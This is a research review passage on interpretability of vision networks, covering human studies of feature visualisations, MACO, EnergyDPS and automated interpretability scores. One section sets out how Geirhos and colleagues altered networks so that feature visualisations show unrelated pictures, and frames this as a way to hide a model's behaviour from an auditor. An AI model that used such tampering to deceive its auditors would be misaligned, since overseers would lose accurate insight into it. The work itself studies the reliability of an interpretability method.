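The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a network comes from chess. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for directions in its activations that might represent concepts unknown to human players. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system, and they compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to check that the concept was new.

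Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied examples of these concepts for a fixed time, and all four performed better afterwards than at baseline. This is encouraging, but with only four players, all of them would improve one time in sixteen even if each were equally likely to improve or get worse. Practice with this kind of exercise may also have helped.

The result only partly applies to images. Everything that matters in a chess position is visible on the board, so the grandmasters had to learn what to look for and what it meant, but didn't have to perceive anything new. This resembles learning to notice a change from fine to coarse detail, not learning to see a pattern hidden in noise. The grandmasters were also exceptional learners who already knew many related concepts, and the researchers had already discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another system.

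Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice task didn't give people a comparable chance to learn, because the feature map changed after every trial. A closer experiment would give each person many trials with one unit, tell them the right answer each time, and then test them on new photographs, with controls against answering by exclusion. Half of the participants could also receive a written description of the feature, to test whether having words for it helps.

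Teaching people would probably help least with patterns they cannot see. A computer can increase the contrast of a faint pattern until people can see it, but Li and colleagues report that images made from non-robust features look like noise. People might learn to recognise a particular kind of noise without being able to connect it to anything else they know.

### When no one can name a feature

If people can't name a feature, it doesn't follow that the feature matches no human concept. Researchers can test the other explanations separately.

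| Possible reason for the failure | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People lack a word | Ask them to predict or locate the response instead of describing it | They succeed |
| They overlook the property | Mark or crop the active region | They do better than without the marking |
| They can't perceive it | Make changes too small for them to notice | The activation changes greatly |
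| The pictures are unhelpful | Explain the same unit with another type of picture | They do better with the new pictures |
| The grouping follows the training task | Train the network again with other labels | No similar unit appears |

Some of these tests give clearer answers than others. Colin and colleagues note that a feature can be active in a predictable place and still defy description, so if people can locate it, that would suggest they only lack the words for it. But they might also find the right place without knowing which property matters there. Changing the pictures seems to have made a difference for the 5b map, which people found hard only with photographs. The perception test can mislead, because curve detectors would fail it despite being easy to describe. If a feature responds strongly to changes people can't see, its description is incomplete, though what the description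 does cover may still be correct.

Several reasons can apply to the same feature. For example, before anyone described high-low frequency detectors, people had no common word for what these units respond to and rarely paid attention to it. A feature may also fail every test because nobody has yet thought of the right description.

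## When the picture is at fault and not the feature

People may fail to understand a feature because the pictures show it badly. This likely happened with the 5b map, which was hard with photographs and easy with feature visualisations. On average, though, photographs helped more in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, where people answered 92% correctly with photographs and 82% with feature visualisations. When people answered correctly, they were also more often very confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline.

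A unit's score with photographs is a poor guide to its score with feature visualisations. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two scores in seven networks and found a moderate correlation in a few networks but no general trend. People's more confident answers were more often correct for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw feature visualisations, so people who misread a feature visualisation may not realise it.

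### One picture or nine

Researchers often publish a single feature visualisation for a unit. In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues tested how much it helps people to see more images, and to see the images that activate a unit least as well as those that activate it most.

| Reference images | Photographs | Feature visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| One maximal image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine maximal and nine minimal images | 91% | 72% |
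| The same eighteen images, first experiment | 92% | 82% |

(The paper's abstract gives 65% instead of 64% for a single feature visualisation.)

Going from one image to eighteen added 18 points with photographs but only 8 with feature visualisations. Extra photographs may help more because their backgrounds and other irrelevant content differ, so each new one rules out some wrong guesses. Nine feature visualisations of the same map may add less information.

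The bottom two rows show the same arrangement of images. Between the two experiments, accuracy hardly changed with photographs but fell by 10 points with feature visualisations, more than differences between participants would readily explain. The lay participants in the second experiment can't explain the drop, since experts did no better. The choice of feature maps is a more likely explanation, because the second experiment had no hand-picked maps and two of its five blocks, 3a and 5b, had seemed slightly harder than the others. How much a feature visualisation helps may therefore depend heavily on the feature map.

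Practice did little to change people's mixed opinions of how intuitive these pictures are. In the second experiment, participants rated the pictures before and after the main trials, and ratings improved slightly for only one of the three maps, from block 4b. A few participants said the pictures were exhausting to make sense of.

### Why synthetic images activate units so strongly

Borowski and colleagues found that feature visualisations almost always activated a feature map about ten times as strongly as the photographs that activated it most. Much of what appears in a photograph has no effect on the feature map's activation or even lowers it, whereas the search for a feature visualisation can change every pixel to raise the activation.

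Repetition alone could explain a large gap, because the researchers measured the average activation over the whole map. Suppose a map has 100 positions, with an activation of 10 wherever there is an eye and 0 elsewhere. In a photograph of a frog, the eyes might cover four positions, so the average is 0.4. If a synthetic image repeats the eyes until they cover 40 positions, the average rises to 4, even though no single eye activates the map more strongly.

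The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by stopping the search as soon as the image activated the map about as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting pictures looked no more like photographs. They had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The search evidently reaches the activation of a good photograph well before it produces a picture people can interpret, so an interpretable picture made this way activates the map more strongly than photographs ever do.

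### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The query images in these experiments were always photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as reference images. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to help people understand how a unit behaves on natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualisation often present its independence from natural images as a strength, because it should isolate what the unit responds to. If it did, people should have been able to apply that information to photographs.

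This is a good answer for predicting which photographs activate a unit. But participants may have relied on scenery, such as the branch under a bird, that appears in both the reference photographs and the maximal query. A feature visualisation that leaves out the branch explains the unit more accurately but is less useful for matching. To test understanding separately from matching, researchers need query images that differ only in whether the important part is visible.

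### Covering part of a photograph

Several of the same researchers ran such a test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of GoogLeNet, made two copies, and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, in the average colour of the pixels it hid. In one copy, they put the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more strongly, which is the one with the important part still visible.

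Both copies show the same scene, so matching the scene to the reference images doesn't help. If a channel responds to a dog's eyes, the participant has to know that a square covering the eyes affects the channel's response more than one covering the body.

The main experiment had 250 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of five types of reference image. Each did 18 trials without feedback. In the blurred condition, the researchers kept only one patch of each photograph sharp, the one that had the most effect on the channel. Two of the researchers also did the task, to show how well people could do if they fully understood it.

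| Reference images | Online participants | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four feature visualisations | 67% | 68% |
| Nine blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The abstract gives 68% for feature visualisations.)

All four types of picture helped a little, and none was clearly better than the others. Feature visualisations were no longer clearly worse than photographs, as we would expect if matching had inflated the score for photographs in the earlier task. But the new task may also have been too hard to reveal a difference, since even the researchers were wrong in more than a quarter of trials.

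People scored 60% without any reference images because they could guess which part of a photograph usually matters. Always choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. People who saw nine pictures of what the channel responds to scored only about four points higher than either rule.

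The researchers also measured agreement between people's answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.33 among people who saw photographs, 0.28 among those who saw no reference images and 0.14 among those who saw feature visualisations. People seem to have interpreted these synthetic images in quite different ways.

Accuracy varied much more between channels than between types of picture. For the channel with the lowest score, Zimmermann and colleagues could not see what it responds to in either the reference images or the photographs to be covered. Changing the type of picture does little to help with a channel like this, although the covered photographs could also contribute to the low score. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. A square of fixed size may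 also cover only part of what affects the activation, or cover a lot that doesn't.

### What the strongest images leave out

Pictures can be accurate but incomplete. Borowski and colleagues mention the concern that feature visualisations leave out features that produce, say, 70% of the highest activation. Showing only the photographs that produce the highest activations has the same weakness.

This may help explain why people did much worse in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues when the query photographs came from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. The reference photographs came from the top 180. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs, so more than 10,000 of them activate the unit more strongly than even a query at the 99th percentile does. This test used ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million captioned images.

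With feature visualisations as references, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers didn't test them on the harder queries. By an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty, but accuracy also fell rapidly on those 63 alone.

The easiest units did not reliably stay easy. Some of this is probably noise, because each unit's score rests on few answers. Some units may also respond to different things at lower activation levels, rather than to weaker versions of what their strongest images show. The reference images for those units would not show what the units respond to in the queries. Researchers could test this by adding reference photographs from the same percentile as the queries. If accuracy recovered, the original references would have been incomplete. If it didn't, the feature would be a more likely cause, though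 the weaker photographs might also be harder to read.

### Pictures that have nothing to do with the unit

The pictures discussed so far at least show something that activates the unit in the network as trained. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) set out to build networks whose feature visualisations show nothing about how units respond to photographs. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant images.

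Their first method adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Suppose unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. The researchers train a classifier, *E*, that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy task, because a feature visualisation starts as noise and looks artificial at every step of the search. Three more units complete the circuit. In a simple form, with a large constant *k*, they calculate

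$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is 0 and *A* equals *F*. For a synthetic image, *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. With *k* = 100, the activations might be as follows.

| Image | *D* | *F* | *E* | *B* | *C* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
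| Synthetic image of feathers | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic image of a doughnut | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Activation maximisation on *A* produces a doughnut, although *A* responds only to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's visualisation showed the picture for a different unit. In a variant, they replaced *D* with a filter for a fixed pattern, and the units' visualisations showed the Mona Lisa. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

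The second method needs no classifier because it uses the large gap in activation between synthetic images and photographs. The researchers add a filter to a unit and set the filter's threshold too high for any photograph to reach. For example, if photographs never raise the filter's value above 10, they subtract 10 and set negative results to zero. The filter then adds nothing for any photograph, but adds 90 for a synthetic image that raises its value to 100. The filter combines the unit's own weights with a pattern the researchers choose. As the search raises the unit's activation, it also pushes the filter past its threshold, after which the chosen pattern dominates the picture. In one layer of ResNet-50, the researchers made all 512 units produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

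Both methods require someone to alter the network. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from an auditor, but accept that this may rarely be plausible. More importantly, the methods show that activation maximisation does not guarantee that a picture is related to the photographs that activate a unit.

### Checking an ordinary network

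Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens without tampering by comparing how a standard network processes feature visualisations and photographs. They started from a unit in the last layer, such as the one for cats, because its label shows which photographs it should respond to. A good visualisation of what the cat unit detects should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

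The check therefore compares, in each layer, the activations produced by the feature visualisation with those produced by photographs of cats. The similarity between two photographs of cats serves as a high baseline, and the similarity between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane as a low one. Geirhos and colleagues report that the network processes feature visualisations and natural images largely along different paths, and conclude that the visualisations don't explain how it processes natural images.

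That conclusion may be stronger than the test supports. Even an ideal feature visualisation should differ somewhat from photographs, because it leaves out backgrounds such as a sofa or garden and so activates fewer of the units that respond to them. A visualisation could therefore fail the test and still correctly show that the unit responds to whiskers. But the result is a reason for researchers to check a visualisation against photographs before relying on it, for example by covering the whiskers and seeing whether the activation falls.

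Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature visualisation can be guaranteed reliable only for a very small set of functions. The guarantee requires already knowing a lot about the network.

How much an image reveals about a unit depends on what the reader already knows about the unit. If a unit's activation is a weighted sum of pixels, and all images have the same overall magnitude, then the image that activates it most is a scaled copy of the weights. This image describes the unit completely, but only to someone who knows that the unit is a weighted sum. Without this knowledge, a function's maximum reveals little about the rest of the function. For example, two units could both have an activation of 10 for the same synthetic image, while one is inactive for all photographs and the other has an activation of 9 for every dog.

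The theorem rules out a guarantee for unknown networks, but it doesn't imply that most pictures are wrong. Feature visualisations did help people in the forced-choice task. Geirhos and colleagues also consider the method useful, and they suggest building networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable.

### MACO and the problem of fine detail

Older methods also produce poor pictures for some newer networks. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings chosen for GoogLeNet did not carry over to other networks, and that even two units in the same layer could need different settings. They left vision transformers out of the tests with synthetic images because they found no sound method that gave understandable pictures.

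*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to excess fine detail. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine. The *magnitude* of each wave is its strength, and its *phase* determines where its light and dark bands fall. When the researchers applied the method of Olah and colleagues to a vision transformer, the resulting pictures had far more of their energy in fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks.

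Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *r* holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and ℱ⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The activation *a* is averaged over small random changes τ to the image, namely cropping and added noise. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because perception experiments have shown that people recognise objects mainly from the phases.

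The magnitudes also determine an image's overall contrast, so the search can no longer raise the activation by increasing the contrast. MACO also records which parts of the image affected the activation most during the search and makes the other parts transparent, so people are less likely to interpret them.

The fixed magnitudes are still an assumption about how a picture should look. A photograph of a striped shirt has stronger waves in one direction than the average photograph does. MACO might therefore work poorly for a feature such as the one in block 3a that distinguishes horizontal from vertical stripes.

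### Sampling images instead of finding the best one

In their May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues argue that both a list of the strongest photographs and a single optimised image give a distorted view of a feature. They propose to describe how the feature would change the whole range of natural images. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a natural image *x* and *s*(*x*) is the feature's activation, they want samples from

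$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where β sets how strongly to favour activation and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

Suppose a feature responds to dogs, and there are only three kinds of photograph.

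| Kind of photograph | Activation | Share of all photographs | Share with β = 1 | Share above a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 0% |
| Dog in the distance | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Dog's face in close-up | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 100% |

The cut-off leaves only close-ups, so a viewer might conclude that the feature responds to faces. The reweighted sample makes close-ups much more common but keeps the distant dogs. With β = 2, about 84% of the sample would be close-ups, so the choice of β still matters.

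No one knows *p*(*x*) exactly, so Zhou and colleagues use a *diffusion model*, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. At every step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, calculates how to change it to raise the feature's activation, and nudges the process in that direction.

They tested it on 100 features found in the vision network DINOv3 by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. For each feature, raters saw sets of four generated images without knowing which method had made them, described what the images had in common, and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. Four people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model with text prompts. Two AI systems also gave EnergyDPS the highest scores. The raters' descriptions agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than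 for the other methods.

The result is encouraging, but the raters only gave their impressions of clarity and didn't have to predict the feature's response to a new image. They also didn't score real photographs, the baseline that outperformed older feature visualisations, so the study can't show whether EnergyDPS beats that baseline. The researchers tuned each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four photographs that activated it most. The raters therefore didn't test what may be the approach's main advantage, that it can include weaker responses.

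Fel and colleagues avoid generative models because the picture mixes what the feature responds to with what the generator has learned about images. A diffusion model asked for a bird may add a branch, which brings back the problem that synthetic images were supposed to solve. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that relying on natural images may favour plausible scenes and miss unnatural things that matter to the network. Pictures from such a method may be easier to read than MACO's, but their details need the same checking as those in photographs.

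### A procedure for finding the fault

When people fail on a unit, a researcher can look for the fault in the pictures before blaming the feature.

1. *Change the pictures and keep the queries.* Test new participants with photographs, with feature visualisations and with a mixture. If people succeed with any of them, the feature is probably understandable and the first pictures were at fault. Small differences need many answers. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 90%, a researcher needs about 60 answers for each type of picture.

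2. *Make a second set of the same type.* Run the optimisation again from other random starts and with other settings, or draw other photographs from the top of the ranking. If accuracy changes a lot, the original set was unrepresentative.

3. *Check the pictures against the network.* Compare a synthetic image's activation with that of the strongest photographs, and see whether it activates similar units in earlier layers. Large differences are a reason to distrust the picture, though they don't prove that it is wrong.

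4. *Check that success means understanding.* Cover the supposed feature in a photograph and ask people to predict the effect. If they succeed with whole photographs but fail here, they may have been matching scenes. It is worth trying squares of several sizes, since a badly placed or badly sized one can make the task impossible.

5. *Try weaker queries.* If people do well with extreme queries but badly at the 99th percentile, add reference photographs from that level. A recovery would mean that the first set left something out.

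6. *Then examine the feature.* If people still fail, the unit may mix several features or respond to something they overlook or can't see, and the tests for those explanations become worthwhile.

One set of pictures that works, with controls for matching and exclusion, is enough to show that people can understand a feature. If every available set fails, the feature is more likely to be hard to understand, but a better picture might still work.

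## Which measurable properties go with easy and difficult features

Testing whether people understand a unit takes dozens of responses. GoogLeNet alone has about 7,000 units, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. If a computer could measure some property that predicts which units people find difficult, researchers could avoid most of this work. That property might also explain what makes a unit difficult.

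### Human scores for 767 units

Zimmermann and colleagues released their forced-choice results as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), to help researchers find measurable properties that go with easy and difficult features. It covers 767 units from nine networks and contains more than 130,000 responses, each with the person's choice, confidence and reaction time. Of these, 76,000 passed the quality checks. The others failed for reasons such as the person missing easy trials, rushing, or nearly always choosing the image in the same position. More than 10,000 failed only because the person had taken part before.

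The nine networks had similar average scores, but units within the same network differed a lot. The researchers tested two possible explanations for these differences.

### Concentrated and sparse activation

The first idea was that a unit is easier to understand if it responds to one place in an image. People might notice a response concentrated on a dog's nose more readily than one spread over the whole photograph. For the convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the average local contrast of each unit's feature maps over the ImageNet validation photographs. The rank correlation between this contrast and the human scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across networks, so the relationship was weak and its direction was inconsistent.

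Local contrast is only a rough measure of concentration, because a feature map that alternates between high and low values has strong contrast everywhere, while one with a single bright spot has strong contrast just around the spot. The average contrast also covers all the validation photographs, most of which show little of what the unit responds to.

The second idea was that a rarely active unit responds to something specific, which people should find easier to recognise. The researchers measured this sparseness in two ways. One was the share of positions in a unit's feature maps with a value of zero or less, averaged over the validation photographs. The other was the share of photographs for which the whole map was zero or less. A unit that responds to one small spot in every photograph, for example, is very sparse by the first measure but not sparse at all by the second. Neither measure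 was meaningfully related to the human scores.

A unit can respond to very few photographs and still be hard to understand. It might respond only to one faint texture, or to both lipsticks and boars.

### Replacing the participant with a measure of similarity

A more successful approach was to have a computer do the participant's task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) call the result the *Machine Interpretability Score* in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score relies on DreamSim, which compares images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and was tuned to match people's judgements of image similarity.

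For a query image *q*, let *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) be its average similarity to the reference images that activate the unit most, and *s*(*q*, *E*⁻) its average similarity to those that activate it least. The program calculates

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^{+}) - s(q, E^{-}), \qquad p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^{+}) - \Delta(q^{-})]\bigr)$$

where *q*⁺ is the query that activates the unit more, *q*⁻ is the other one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The result, *p*, is the probability of choosing correctly. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials with different images.

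The researchers fitted only one number to human answers, α, using 5% of the units in IMI, and they report it as 0.16. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a *p* above 0.66, yet many units score above 0.9. The researchers presumably divide by 0.16 instead, as the examples below do.

| Trial | Similarity of *q*⁺ to strongest and weakest images | Similarity of *q*⁻ to strongest and weakest images | *p* |
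|---|---|---|---|
| *q*⁺ resembles the strongest images | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.87 |
| *q*⁻ resembles the weakest images | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Neither query resembles either set | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50 |

In the second trial, the program finds the answer by elimination and scores as high as in the first. The Machine Interpretability Score therefore has the same weakness as the human task it imitates.

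It imitates that task very well, with a correlation with the human scores of 0.80 across the units in IMI and 0.98 for averages over whole networks. Each unit's human score rests on only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the resulting noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82. Contrast and sparseness had the same human scores to predict, so the noise can't explain why they failed.

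The researchers then used the score to predict results for untested units. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The predicted average accuracy was 0.99 for the easy units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the difficult ones. When 236 people did the task, they scored highest on the units predicted to be easiest and lowest on those predicted to be hardest, and their accuracy was close to the predictions.

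These results support Borowski and colleagues' suspicion that diverse reference images are one cause of difficulty. Their study had no measure of diversity. The Machine Interpretability Score is high when the photographs that activate a unit most strongly resemble one another more than they resemble those that activate it least, and it predicts human accuracy about as well as the data allow. However, people can choose correctly just by comparing images, so the score's accuracy may reflect the design of the task more than people's understanding of the unit.

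### Results for 70 million units

Because the score needs no human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could calculate it for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimated that doing this with people would cost over a billion dollars.

The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet, from 2014, had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in every network, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In the networks whose units varied most, the scores formed two groups, a large one with high scores and a smaller one just above 0.5, where people can learn almost nothing about a unit from its photographs.

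Differences in the share of very difficult units are enough to produce the whole range of network averages. Suppose every network had only two kinds of unit, scoring 0.92 and 0.55. A network with 3% of the difficult kind would average 0.91, and one with 32% would average 0.80. So a low average doesn't necessarily mean that all of a network's units are somewhat harder to understand. In a later study, Colin and colleagues describe these difficult units as linked to superposition, which would make sense if the units respond to several unrelated things.

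Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine networks in IMI had shown no such relationship when people saw photographs, but a correlation of this size would be easy to miss with only nine networks.

### Depth, width and training

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether a layer's position predicts how easy its units are to interpret. Position made little difference in most networks, but in the CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B, units in later layers were clearly easier. The correlation was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder. But the CLIP networks had also learned from captions instead of category labels, so the amount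 of data may not be the reason.

Across 835 networks, average scores start high, fall over roughly the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. A study with a few dozen units per network could easily miss this pattern. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85, but this was calculated from averages over 30 groups of layers. Averaging removes the differences between individual units, so depth would predict a single unit's score much less accurately.

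Units in relatively wide layers also scored higher on average, at least in convolutional and linear layers. The superposition hypothesis predicts this, because fewer features have to share units when a layer has more of them. But width often correlates with depth, and Zimmermann and colleagues didn't separate their effects. Scores also differed slightly by layer type, with linear layers scoring highest, followed by convolutional layers and then layers that only rescale the activations.

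The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training images. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, mostly because of its later layers, and then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. The researchers guess that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, which help a little with many categories, and then replaces them with more complex features that people find harder to recognise. They found examples of units whose photographs fit this explanation, but didn't test it further.

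The network scored above chance even before training, when its units had random weights. The units' pictures suggested that they depended heavily on colour. People can easily tell a set of mostly green photographs from a set of mostly red ones, so a unit can score fairly well without having learned anything.

In an exploratory comparison, directions from two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored no better than the original units. In the 2024 experiments by Colin and colleagues, people did better with directions than with units, but those directions came from matrix factorisation.

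### Clarity and polysemanticity

A low Machine Interpretability Score doesn't distinguish units that mix two clear concepts from units that respond to nothing recognisable. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, propose separate measures for these cases. They take the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, crop them to the parts that matter for the activation, and use a network such as CLIP to turn each crop into an embedding *v*.

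*Clarity* is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the *m* crops:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

To calculate *polysemanticity*, they sort the crops into two clusters, add up the embeddings in each cluster to get *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub>, and see how far the sums point in different directions:

$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(V_1, V_2)$$

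Suppose that each unit has four crops, whose embeddings all have length 1.

| Unit | Similarities between crops | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dogs | 0.9 for every pair | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two dogs and two mazes | 0.9 within each kind, 0.3 between kinds | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Four crops with only a vague likeness | 0.5 for every pair | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The last two units have the same clarity, but the one that mixes dogs and mazes has twice the polysemanticity of the vague one. Researchers might look for better directions for the mixed unit and better pictures for the vague one. Neither measure uses the photographs that activate a unit least, so what a unit excludes can't raise its scores.

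A feature that people could understand can still have low clarity. Dreyer and colleagues point out that clarity falls when a concept is so abstract that its examples look unrelated at first glance. This might be true of the high-low frequency detectors, since the photographs that activate them most strongly show things like a microphone and a hummingbird.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures with people's perceptions in a user study, where the polysemanticity formula above did better than an alternative based on how much clarity rises within each cluster. They also report that wider and more accurate networks tend to have more specialised units with a single meaning. Results from the Machine Interpretability Score agree about width but not about accuracy. Differences between the two approaches, such as the cropping and the number of networks, might explain the disagreement.

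Automated scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that, for language-model features, a rule that ignored the explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on partly reconstructed tests, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read them.

### Scale did not help in 2023

Zimmermann and colleagues chose their nine networks to test whether larger networks or more training data make units easier to understand. The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. There was reason to expect both effects, since a larger network has more units to devote to separate features, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

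Neither kind of scale made features easier to interpret. With photographs as references, people answered about 80% of trials correctly for every network, and they did worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. Networks that made more human-like decisions were no easier to interpret. Training on adversarial examples helped when people saw feature visualisations. With these, people did better on the ResNet-50 trained this way than on any other network except GoogLeNet, although photographs were still much more useful.

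The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points between networks, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The averages of all 835 networks in the later study span only about 11 points. The earlier study could therefore have missed smaller effects of scale, and differences in how often people could answer by exclusion could have hidden some of them.

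### Six vision transformers in 2026

Colin and colleagues (2026) avoided exclusion by asking people to point to features and describe them. They compared two vision transformers trained with labels, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four *foundation models*, which are networks trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B. The table gives the typical score for each network, with localizability on a scale from 0 to 100.

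| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on every measure of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet the model came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. If people had only rated how well they understood the features, DINOv2 might have ranked first. Colin and colleagues note that researchers have treated DINOv2 as a model of interpretable representations.

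The gap in localizability between supervised networks and foundation models depends partly on the heatmap method. With HSIC heatmaps instead of RISE ones, ViT-B still scored highest (73.8), but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were close behind, and ViT-S fell below both (69.2). DINOv2 (64.9) and SigLIP (57.8) still scored lowest. The evidence that these two models score low seems stronger than the evidence for a general difference between supervised networks and foundation models.

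The choice of images may also favour the supervised networks. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoders on ImageNet photographs and tested the features that mattered most for recognising ImageNet categories. These features may be especially clear in a network trained to name objects. CLIP or DINOv2 could have equally clear features for things that ImageNet doesn't label, but the researchers wouldn't have tested them.

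### Performance and interpretability

Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's performance is a poor guide to whether people can understand its features. They compared the scores with performance on three tasks: classifying photographs, dividing them into labelled regions, and deciding which parts of an image belong to the same object. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

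But six networks are too few to rule out a relationship. An exact test at the 5% threshold requires a rank correlation of about 0.89, so even fairly strong relationships would fail it. The correlations for the first two tasks were all negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, while those for deciding which parts belong together were close to zero. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, close to the −0.5 that Zimmermann and colleagues found for the Machine Interpretability Score in 835 networks. Both studies are consistent with a moderate tendency for more accurate networks to be harder to understand.

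### Locality

The property that best predicted the scores was *locality*, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small region of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer formula from the 2024 comparison of units and directions, with *x* now standing for the values of the *n* pixels in a heatmap:

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

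For a heatmap with four pixels and values (3, 1, 0, 0), ‖*x*‖₁ is 3 + 1 = 4 and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of 3² + 1², or 3.16. Their ratio is 1.26, and the square root of *n* is 2, so *H* = (2 − 1.26)/(2 − 1) = 0.74.

| Heatmap | *H* |
|---|---|
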